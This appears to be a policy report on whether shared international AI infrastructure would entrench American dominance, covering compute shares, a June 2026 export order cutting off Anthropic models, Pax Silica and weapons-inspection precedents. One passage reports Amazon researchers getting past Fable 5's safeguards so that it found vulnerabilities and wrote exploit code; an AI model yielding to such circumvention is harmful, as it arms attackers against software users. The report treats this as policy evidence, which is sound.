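# Shared international AI infrastructure and the fear of American dominance: how the power would arise and how governance could limit it

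## What shared AI infrastructure is and why other states fear American control

Shared artificial intelligence (AI) infrastructure consists of AI models, computing facilities or AI-analysed monitoring networks that several states use or govern together. One reason to share is that few states can pay for the most advanced systems alone. Another is that some dangers, such as disease outbreaks and secret weapons work, cross borders. A recurring objection is that any such programme, however open its membership, would strengthen the United States most. American companies build most of the strongest AI models and own most of the hardware, so the United States would probably supply whatever other states decide to share.

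### Three ways of sharing

In a joint project, several governments fund and oversee the development of advanced AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposed one for "bridge powers", its term for mid-sized economies with substantial AI talent and resources. Members would pool data centres, researchers and data to train models that none of them could afford alone. The paper cites CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents.

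States can also rely on the same models and chips, which in practice means that one country supplies them and the others build on them. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made worldwide adoption of American AI technology a policy goal. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the accompanying offer to help partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on American infrastructure.

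A monitoring network pools sensors, inspections and data feeds from many states and uses AI to search the data for signs of danger. Trump's September 2025 plan to use AI to verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons would be an example.

The United States could gain a different advantage in each of these cases. A supplier of chips or models can stop supplying them. In a monitoring network, the member with the best analysts may learn things that the others miss. The host of a joint project may end up in permanent control of its results.

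### Who has the compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train it on very large numbers of specialised chips. The chips and data centres used to train and run AI are called compute. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who has the weights and enough compute can run the model, so a government that has the weights but owns no data centre still depends on someone else's.

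Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of world compute at about 75 percent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5. The first two figures come from May 2025 data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the dataset is a sample covering only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, though its compilers thought the split between countries was broadly representative.

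Newer estimates rest on customs records. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated that 72 percent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 was in the United States and about 10 percent in China, counting the chips China makes itself. EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute's *AI Competitiveness Tracker* (2026) has the fullest breakdown, from data retrieved in November 2026: 72 percent for the United States, 9.9 for China, 5.1 for the EU, 1.6 for Japan, 1.2 for the United Kingdom and about 10 for everyone else. China's apparent fall from 15 to 10 percent is weak evidence of a real decline because it is partly due to the change of method. The American share seems to be rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the Epoch figures, puts it at 78 percent of the compute added in the first half of 2026. The same report puts China at 18 percent by number of chips,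 which is higher than its share of compute because many Chinese chips are weak.

The Chinese figures are the least certain. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 Nvidia H100 equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all Chinese compute. If China's 9.9 percent share excludes all of these chips, a rough correction would raise it to about 15 percent, which would not change the overall picture.

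Control can be measured by ownership as well as location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. American firms often build data centres abroad, so a shared programme that rents computing power in Europe could easily be renting it from an American company. But the United States does not make most of the chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. The American position therefore depends on a foreign chokepoint, a place in the supply chain whose controller can cut others off.

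### The objection as an argument

The fear of American dominance is easier to test as a series of claims:

1. The leading power supplies most of the parts of any shared system.
2. Supplying the parts brings control over the other users, or information about them.
3. Open membership does not remove that control or information.
4. Therefore sharing widens the leading power's lead.

The compute figures support the claim about supply for any programme that buys what the market offers. They are less informative about programmes that try to avoid American parts, such as the bridge-power partnership that Abecassis and colleagues propose, which would aim to use as little foreign-owned compute as possible.

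Abecassis and colleagues list what a state that supplies AI could do to the states that depend on it: copy the sensitive data they send to its models, degrade the service or cut it off, withhold the best capabilities, build its own values into the models, and worsen the terms of trade. These are possibilities, and evidence of what a government will actually do has to come from cases, such as the June 2026 order under American export law that led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models. For the claim about information, the relevant evidence is the record of international monitoring bodies and which members learned most from them.

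Membership gives a state a say in how shared infrastructure is run, but the supplier's power comes from its laws and hardware, so there is good reason to doubt that membership cancels that power. This report tests the question against the voting and ownership rules of existing international bodies and against technical designs that might take power away from the supplier. One design divides a cryptographic key so that no country can use it alone. Another gives overseers only agreed findings, not the raw data.

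The first three claims, if true, show that the United States would hold power inside a shared system. They do not establish the fourth, that its lead would widen, because that also depends on what would happen without the system.

### What governments have said

Chinese officials have made this complaint most bluntly. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu condemned "high fences around a small yard" and "artificially imposed technological barriers". CSIS reads both phrases as references to American export controls, which require a government licence to send technology to foreigners. China also warned that AI governance could become "a game of the club of wealthy nations".

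Europeans discuss the issue in terms of dependence and self-determination. In *Speech by FM Elina Valtonen at Chatham House, London*, Finland's foreign minister called for a Europe able to "decide its own destiny on its own terms", and named capacity, competition and control as the conditions for this. In the Finnish foreign ministry's *Foreign Minister Valtonen to appoint expert group*, she said that AI's effect on "the international balance of power and the sovereignty and security of states" has received too little attention.

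AI came up in 128 of the 194 national statements at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects what governments outside the Western AI powers and China said that week. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but added that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados wanted "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models. South Africa's Ronald Lamola demanded an African stake in the rules and pointedly mentioned the continent's critical minerals.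 The global South was divided, however. Nigeria's vice president refused to "surrender our technological future to paranoia", and President Milei of Argentina objected to giving governments any power over AI innovation.

Much of this is a fear of being left out rather than dominated. A government that expects to be excluded has a reason to want shared infrastructure, even with a large American role in it, while one that worries about dependence has a reason to stay away if American firms supply the parts. Dar's warning fits the concern about exclusion better, and it applies to any small group of countries or companies that controls access, including Chinese ones. Jaishankar's position is closer to the concern about dependence.

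### The opposite fear in Washington

American officials worry that international arrangements would constrain the United States and help China. This position is fairly recent. According to CSIS, Washington endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019, helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020 and led a UN resolution on AI in 2024. It broke with that approach at the Security Council in September 2025, when the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In its AI Action Plan that July, the administration had already criticized "burdensome regulations" in international proposals and Chinese influence over the bodies that make them.

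The American position has since hardened. In June 2026 Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg urged countries to pursue "innovation sovereignty" instead of trying to control every layer of their own technology. *US rejects global AI governance* (IANS, 2026) reports this as a call for partnerships among free-market economies. On 21 September Finland and Norway launched a call for testing before release, independent evaluation and a possible international institution. Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*), but the United States did not join (Hallas, 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*). The next day Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, 2026, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation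 on AI*). On 23 September Kratsios told the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation records one exception, a narrow agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents.

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that American courts would enforce a treaty at home while the Chinese leadership evaded it. They also argue that slowing everyone down would help China catch up, since it is behind in foundation models and hardware. In their view, verification cannot solve these problems, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and because neither computing time nor model weights can be readily inspected. That last claim seems too strong, since Epoch AI can estimate whole countries' compute from customs records.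 But its range for smuggled chips is so wide that a determined cheat could hide a lot of compute, so Dodge and Hochberg's narrower point about the difficulty of catching cheats is well supported.

Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s for sharing civilian nuclear technology, is evidence against other states' fear of American dominance. Some of the knowledge and trained staff ended up in other countries' weapons programmes. If shared AI infrastructure leaked in the same way, it would narrow the American lead. Washington's fear of losing that lead and other states' fear of American dominance cannot both be justified for the same arrangement, but each can be justified for a different one. A joint project that trains foreign researchers and hands out copies of the weights spreads capability, while a service that runs only in American data centres does not.

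### An American-led body and a Chinese-led one

In May 2026 OpenAI supported a global AI governance body led by the United States, with China as a member. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, the body would develop safety benchmarks for advanced models, share information on risks and vulnerabilities, and coordinate policy on high-risk uses. Such a body could be quite useful for safety, but it would also clearly fit the objection, because the United States would still lead it even with China as a member. The White House has not become more enthusiastic about global governance since then.

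China has gone further and founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, its seat, on 16 July 2026. The signatories include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). President Xi Jinping called WAICO an answer to the Global South, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the same conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years.

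The agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter, but China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as a push to shape governance outside the UN system. Dodge and Hochberg see a structure in which Beijing sets the rules. Other states suspect Washington of the same thing, and both suspicions should be tested by asking whether the sponsor gains control or information that the other members lack. WAICO's seat in Shanghai and China's offer of training are not enough to answer that question.

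### More power than under which alternative?

Any claim that sharing would strengthen the United States has to compare the outcome with what would happen without the shared programme. Suppose, as an illustration, that the United States starts with 72 of every 100 units of power, matching its present share of compute, and that a shared programme creates 20 new units. If the United States receives 10 of them, it has 82 of 120. Its share falls to 68 percent, while the gap between it and the rest of the world stays at 44 units. If it receives 14, its share still falls slightly, but the gap grows to 52. Its share rises only if it takes more than 72 percent of the gains. People who agree on all the facts can therefore still disagree about whether the American lead has widened, depending on whether they measure it by the gap or the share.

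The sum unrealistically assumes that nothing else changes. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* forecasts that in 2031 China will have about 15 percent of global compute, Europe about 5 percent and the rest of the world outside the United States about 11 percent. The United States would then have a little under 70 percent even without a shared programme. On this forecast, much of the dominance that critics fear would arise anyway, and a shared programme would be at fault only if it added to it.

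Whether a joint project benefits a state also depends on the alternative it is compared with. Abecassis and colleagues compare four ways for a mid-sized state to get frontier AI. Importing closed models leaves the state some months behind the frontier and at risk of losing access. Adopting open models, whose weights anyone can download, reduces the dependence but lengthens the lag. National champions are expensive and fall behind, so Abecassis and colleagues favour the fourth option, a partnership. If a state would otherwise buy American models on its own, a joint project that gave it a vote and a guaranteed right of access could leave it better off, even with the United States in the lead. The same offer looks worse if the state could realistically join a project without the United States. Dodge and Hochberg use an American lead free of any international limits as their baseline, and almost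 any common rule counts as a loss by that standard.

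## Cutting off access by law

The company that runs an American model must obey the law of the country where it is based, whether a state buys the model on its own or shares it with its neighbours. In June 2026 the American government used this legal power over two of Anthropic's models, and users worldwide lost access to them the same night. The case is the most direct evidence available on whether supplying the parts of a shared system gives the supplier control over the other users.

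### When a hub gives a state power

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain when a state can use an economic network to coerce others. They describe a network as a set of connected nodes, such as banks or internet exchanges. Newcomers tend to connect to the nodes that most others already use, so a few nodes become hubs that carry most of the traffic. Leaving an established hub is hard unless many other users leave at the same time.

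To exploit a hub, a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over it, and domestic laws and agencies that allow the state to give the hub orders. It can then limit or penalise other countries' use of the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect the information that passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. If the hubs are in several countries, those countries may have to act together.

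A state may be able to gather information through a network without being able to deny other states access to it. In 2019 Farrell and Newman judged that the United States could gather information from internet companies under its jurisdiction, but lacked the domestic institutions to order those companies to cut other states off. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could do both, as long as they agreed.

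The history of SWIFT, the service through which banks send each other payment instructions, is a warning for anyone designing shared AI infrastructure. SWIFT began in 1973 as a cooperative of European and American banks, many of which feared depending on a rival system owned by the bank now called Citibank. They put the headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under EU sanctions, and by 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. Shared ownership and a neutral location did not prevent it from becoming a chokepoint, because so many banks had joined that exclusion became a serious punishment.

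AI models fit the theory less well. A messaging service becomes more useful as more banks join, but a model works about as well for one customer as for a million, and a customer can switch to a competitor. Farrell and Newman exclude commodities that have many suppliers and need no network from their theory. A shared programme could make switching harder, though, if its members built their common systems around one company's model, because they would have to agree on a replacement and move together.

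### From Project Glasswing to the shutdown

In April 2026, Anthropic began offering its Claude Mythos Preview model to about 50 partners through Project Glasswing, a programme that lets organisations find and fix flaws in their software before attackers do. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that the programme would extend to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water and health care. The countries included France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to a Financial Times report cited in TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was about to become the first EU body with access.

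On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

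The government learned of the Amazon report and acted on Friday 12 June. Its letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order took effect immediately and barred every foreign national from both models, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's older models kept working.

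Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. It is less clear which institutions lost Mythos. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) names ENISA and NATO among them, but also reports that ENISA was still negotiating for access a few days earlier. The partners in the 2 June extension were due to get the older Mythos Preview. Some foreign partners may have kept that model, since Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models.

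The danger seems to have been smaller than the response suggests. Anthropic repeated the exploit demonstration on other models, and every model it tried could produce the exploit, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and some of Anthropic's own much weaker models. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also cites a Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading.

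### A new use of export law

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. The department sends such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Because the department does not publish the letters, a foreign government that depends on the service may learn of the order only when the service stops.

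*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the two legal grounds. The first was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a rule about exports that might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

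Commerce had to interpret both grounds very broadly. It had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated use over the internet as an export, although it had concluded in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner in the world. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

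The US government already had jurisdiction over Anthropic, so it met Farrell and Newman's first condition. In the letter, the Commerce Department claimed the domestic authority that their second condition requires.

### Getting access back

On 26 June a second letter restored access to Mythos 5 for certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. All of these partners were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Commerce withdrew all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over foreign Glasswing partners' access to Mythos 5.

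Anthropic had to agree to conditions, which *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists from a letter by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also offered government evaluators earlier access to new models and advance copies of its threat reports. Foreign governments had no part in these terms, although their citizens were the people the order named. The reporting duty also gives Washington some of the informational advantage that Farrell and Newman describe, because American officials will presumably learn of misuse abroad before the government of the country concerned does.

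Two White House offices asked OpenAI, without a formal order, to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. The request carried a good deal of weight because the government had just shut down a competitor's product. It was the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI opened the model to about 20 companies (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)). OpenAI presented this as voluntary cooperation but objected to making the process permanent, partly because it kept the best tools from "global partners who need them" (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*). After a Commerce Department centre tested the model, the administration lifted the limits (Axios'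 *Scoop* (2026)), and OpenAI set the general release for 9 July (Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

### Allied governments respond

Within days, on 16 June, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that the French civil service would get a tool based on models from the French developer Mistral, saying that France could not "rely on the goodwill of certain partners". Bergen and Nussbaum also report in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies* that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the ban proved the danger of relying too much on certain models. Carney had earlier proposed that middle powers share computing resources and use their companies' place in the technology supply chain as leverage.

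The European Commission responded more mildly, saying that the controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026)). Its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, described Europe as an economic opportunity, not a security risk (Newman (2026), in *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*). The Commission then opened talks with the White House, since Anthropic could no longer decide the matter. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web, which names no source for this.

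Some of the alarm was overdone. IAPP disputes that the order was a "kill switch" aimed at Europe and treats it as a security problem that needed better governance. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* found that trust between American and European cyber specialists survived, and that within a week more than 100 senior American and allied experts had called for an end to the restrictions. It also cites reports that Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does. If those reports are right, a cut-off denies allies less than Washington may suppose and gives them a reason to switch suppliers. Cohere, a Canadian developer, reported "huge" new interest after the ban.

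### Pax Silica

In the same weeks, the United States was recruiting allies to Pax Silica, a partnership built on access to American technology. It covers the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration in December 2025, and by August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

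The full declaration appears in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. Signatories say they will work together on investment security and against unfair trade practices by third countries. They recognise the importance of coordinating how they protect sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern", and seek to build only information networks that such countries do not control. In return, they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners", covering the full range of AI technology. The declaration does not define a trusted partner, require notice before a cut-off or provide a way to settle disputes.

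In June, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI opportunity, which commits them to favor pro-growth policies over strict regulation (MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026)). The statement gave the US government support for its position on AI rules.

Critics have mostly focused on the group's effect on countries outside it. Carnegie Endowment (2026), a piece on India's choices, notes that some call the group a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Chinese critics describe a bloc meant to exclude others. But the bargain also looks one-sided for members. A member that gives up Chinese equipment makes a definite sacrifice, while the United States, which has the most AI to withhold, promises only to try to share it. The June order barred citizens of all six of the other founding signatories. However, the rest of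 the declaration is just as loosely worded, so members can evade their own commitments too. Several of them also make chips or equipment that American companies need.

The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June, while the export order was still in force (European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026)). Asked about Anthropic, a State Department representative said that ensuring "American technology dominance" and protecting critical technologies were compatible, and that the coalition was "built exactly on that understanding" (The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026)). That is unlikely to have reassured a government worried about dominance. The EU's signature suggests that it still preferred joining to staying outside.

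### How much the June order proves

American customers lost the models too, so for the first two weeks the order gave them no advantage over foreign ones. The letter allowed Americans to keep their access, and Anthropic cut them off only because it could not tell them apart from foreign customers. Approved American organisations regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, which gave them a brief advantage. A company that learns to verify nationality could carry out the next such order as written.

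The government also seems to have wanted nothing from its allies. It was reacting to a reported security flaw, though some observers suspected a domestic quarrel. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, recalls that the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over contract terms. The case is therefore weak evidence that Washington will use AI access to extract concessions, but strong evidence that it can end that access without consulting anyone. The second finding may be enough for planning purposes, since allies could lose a shared service over a dispute that doesn't involve them.

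The effect of losing access for 18 days depends on what the service is used for. A service that is down for 18 days in a year is available about 95 percent of the time. An office can manage with an older model for that long, as Anthropic's customers could, but a network that monitors for disease outbreaks might miss the period when an early warning would have helped most.

The users in June were mostly commercial customers who had contracts with Anthropic but no agreement with the American government about supply. Members of a treaty-based programme could have such an agreement, and an order that broke it would violate the United States' obligations to all of them at once. Because the users in June had no such legal protection, their case cannot show that it would fail.

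### The American reply

Some American analysts argue that governments worry too much about where their AI runs. *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, defines sovereignty as "continuity under crisis" instead of control over physical location. It cites a 2021 fire in Strasbourg that destroyed a French company's data centre and the data of thousands of customers, and Iranian strikes on the United Arab Emirates that disabled two of Amazon's three data centres in the region. The country's rules on keeping data at home limited Amazon's ability to move work abroad. A large American cloud company with sites on several continents can absorb such shocks better than a national provider can.

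This argument is good for fires and missiles but much weaker for legal orders, because the same government has authority over every site that an American company runs. On 12 June a single letter disabled Fable 5 in all of Anthropic's markets, however many data centres it was running in. The CNAS article, published eight weeks earlier, had suggested that fears of a kill switch might be overblown.

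Two of its proposals are still useful. Confidential computing lets customers process data in a cloud without exposing it to the cloud's owner. This limits surveillance but doesn't prevent a cut-off. Open-weight models help with cut-offs, but under the CNAS proposal the most capable American models would stay closed.

### Which legal immunities would help

International organisations have long needed protection from their host states. Under a 1946 convention, United Nations property is immune from seizure and other government interference, and goods the UN imports or exports for official use are exempt from trade restrictions. The same status could protect chips and model weights owned by a joint project, but the treaty would have to explicitly extend the trade exemption to weights and remote access.

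Immunity of this kind would not have helped ENISA, because Commerce addressed its letter to Anthropic and a customer's immunity does not extend to its supplier. A body that rents its AI needs a promise from the supplier's government about what that government will let its companies do.

The United States has made promises like this before. In its 1947 headquarters agreement with the UN, it agreed to use its powers to keep the headquarters supplied with public services such as water and electricity. If supply is interrupted, it must treat the UN's needs as equal in importance to those of essential American government agencies. A similar clause for AI would have mattered on 26 June, when approved American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. American export regulations also contain a licence exception for international nuclear safeguards and for inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention,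 and a monitoring network could reasonably ask for the same treatment. But the Commerce Department writes those regulations and can change them, so the exemption would be safer in a treaty.

Even a treaty would leave gaps. Congress can override one within the United States by passing a later law, although the international obligation remains. Many economic agreements also let a state depart from them to protect its essential security, the justification Commerce gave in June. Members would have to narrow that exception, for example by requiring notice and an independent ruling. An exemption from export licences would not cover an informal request like the one OpenAI accepted. To cover such requests, the host would have to guarantee members supply on the same terms as its own agencies receive.

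An international body can move its work elsewhere if its host country obstructs it, as the UN did in 1988. The United States had denied a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, who was due to address the General Assembly in New York. The UN's legal counsel considered this a breach of the headquarters agreement. The Assembly could not force the Americans to admit him, so it moved the debate to Geneva. A shared AI programme could also move its work if it held its own copy of the weights and had enough computing power in another country.

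## What a shared monitoring network reveals to its strongest member

A monitoring network can favour the United States even if it runs for years without anyone cutting it off. Every member may receive the same alerts, but the member that builds the equipment, runs the data centre or has the best intelligence services can learn things the others don't. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect. The clearest example is the UN weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s. The main current case is an American plan to use AI to police the ban on biological weapons.

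### From the sensor to the decision

A shared monitoring network might be used to detect secret weapons work. Its cameras, air samplers and satellites collect data, and governments add declarations about their laboratories. The data go to a data centre, where an AI model searches them for anything unusual. The network then alerts its members, who decide whether to ask questions, send inspectors or do something more forceful.

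The country that makes the sensors knows what they can and cannot pick up, and its engineers visit sensitive sites to install and repair them. They can also add parts that collect signals unrelated to the network's purpose. The country that hosts the data centre may be able to read the raw data. Encryption helps, but records of who sent what, and when, can still be revealing. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, warns of this danger even for systems that leave the underlying files under national control.

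The developer of the AI model sees the data used to train it and knows which patterns set off an alert, knowledge that would help a state cheat. DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, note that AI able to spot anomalies can also learn to hide them, and that technically advanced states could use their lead to pursue weapons work while appearing to comply. All three work at the US National Defense University and are mainly worried about America's adversaries, but a member that had trained the shared model would be best placed to hide such work.

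Sending every member the same alerts may do little to limit the strongest member's advantage. Suppose two governments receive the same warning about a building. One also has a satellite overhead, intercepted phone calls and an informant, while the other has only the warning. The first can find out whether the warning is true, decide whether to tell anyone, and act alone.

### Spying through the inspectors in Iraq

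After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM had no aircraft or code-breakers, so it relied on governments for inspectors and equipment, and on an American U-2 spy plane for photographs. In 1995, evidence that Iraq had imported very large amounts of the material used to grow bacteria helped UNSCOM force it to admit it had produced biological agents for weapons.

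Iraqi officials often moved documents and equipment before the UN inspectors arrived. So from 1996 UNSCOM listened to the radio traffic of the units it suspected, and national intelligence agencies decoded it. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who ran much of this work, resigned in 1998. He complained that the United States had taken over the eavesdropping and was giving UNSCOM little of what it learned.

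American intelligence kept another operation secret even from UNSCOM's leaders. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported, citing American officials and documents, that US agencies had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras. For about three years the equipment picked up Iraqi military communications, which were presumably more useful to American military planners than to weapons inspectors. In December 1998 American and British forces bombed Iraq for four days, and their targets included the security services that protected Saddam Hussein. Some analysts suspected that intelligence gathered through UNSCOM had helped planners choose those targets.

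This case supports the fear of American dominance about as strongly as a single case can. The United States supplied the equipment, collected more information than the inspections required and kept the results, all without needing to control UNSCOM's decisions.

The spying also hurt Washington. It confirmed an accusation Iraq had long made, and other members of the Security Council found UNSCOM much harder to defend. The spying did not cause the breakdown of inspections by itself, since Iraq had obstructed them for years and had stopped cooperating before the newspaper reports. UN weapons inspectors did not return until November 2002. The American agencies had lost their best source inside the country, and in 2002 they wrongly concluded that Iraq had stocks of chemical and biological weapons.

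### The rules for UNSCOM's successor

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC in December 1999. Many UNSCOM inspectors had stayed on their own governments' payrolls. UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees paid from Iraqi oil revenue, and the UN Charter forbade them to take instructions from any government. Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led UNMOVIC, accepted tips from intelligence agencies but insisted that UNMOVIC should give them no information in return. UNMOVIC also bought commercial satellite images, which made it less dependent on American ones.

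The one-way rule could not keep all information from flowing back to governments, because a government that suggested a site could learn whether its tip was right by reading the inspectors' report to the Security Council. UNMOVIC also still used American U-2 flights in early 2003. Its inspections lasted less than four months before the invasion, too short a time to show whether the rules would have held.

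Staff rules also cannot stop a member state from intercepting an international body's communications, even if every employee is loyal. In 2004 the Washington Post reported that the United States had intercepted dozens of telephone calls between Iranian diplomats and Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### The American plan for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has 189 members. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors and no agreed way to check whether members comply. Its main source of information is the voluntary annual reports that members submit on topics such as laboratories, vaccine production and disease outbreaks. According to SIPRI, 60 members have reported every year since 2020, and 35 had never reported by mid-2025.

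In 2001, after years of negotiation, the United States rejected a draft verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. American officials argued that it would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Even the strongest member feared what monitoring would reveal. The United States has a large biotechnology industry and biodefence programme, so it has more to expose than most members.

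President Trump's proposal was therefore a surprise. On 23 September 2025 he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, an account by a veteran observer of the convention's meetings, notes that the subject took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech. Neither the White House nor the State Department published a document explaining the plan.

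American officials gave more detail at an event in Geneva on 15 December. The first discussion question on the flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), was "What exactly is AI?" Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments complete their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect biological incidents early and screen orders for synthetic DNA. According to The Trench, he mentioned verification only in the last paragraph of his remarks and did not connect it with AI. Officials from the departments of War, Health and Energy also spoke. The panel sidestepped a non-governmental organisation's questions about how to prepare AI for verification and ensure that it works.

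In March 2026 SIPRI judged that AI verification had not gone beyond exploratory discussion within the Biological Weapons Convention. Since then the negotiations have concentrated on older disputes. A working group of all members has been drafting measures to strengthen the convention, and there is a clear consensus that the next review conference, in 2027, should set up another group on compliance and verification. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes an American proposal in February to limit verification to the convention's first two articles, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing weapons. Many delegations wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include the article on peaceful cooperation, under which developing countries claim access to technology.

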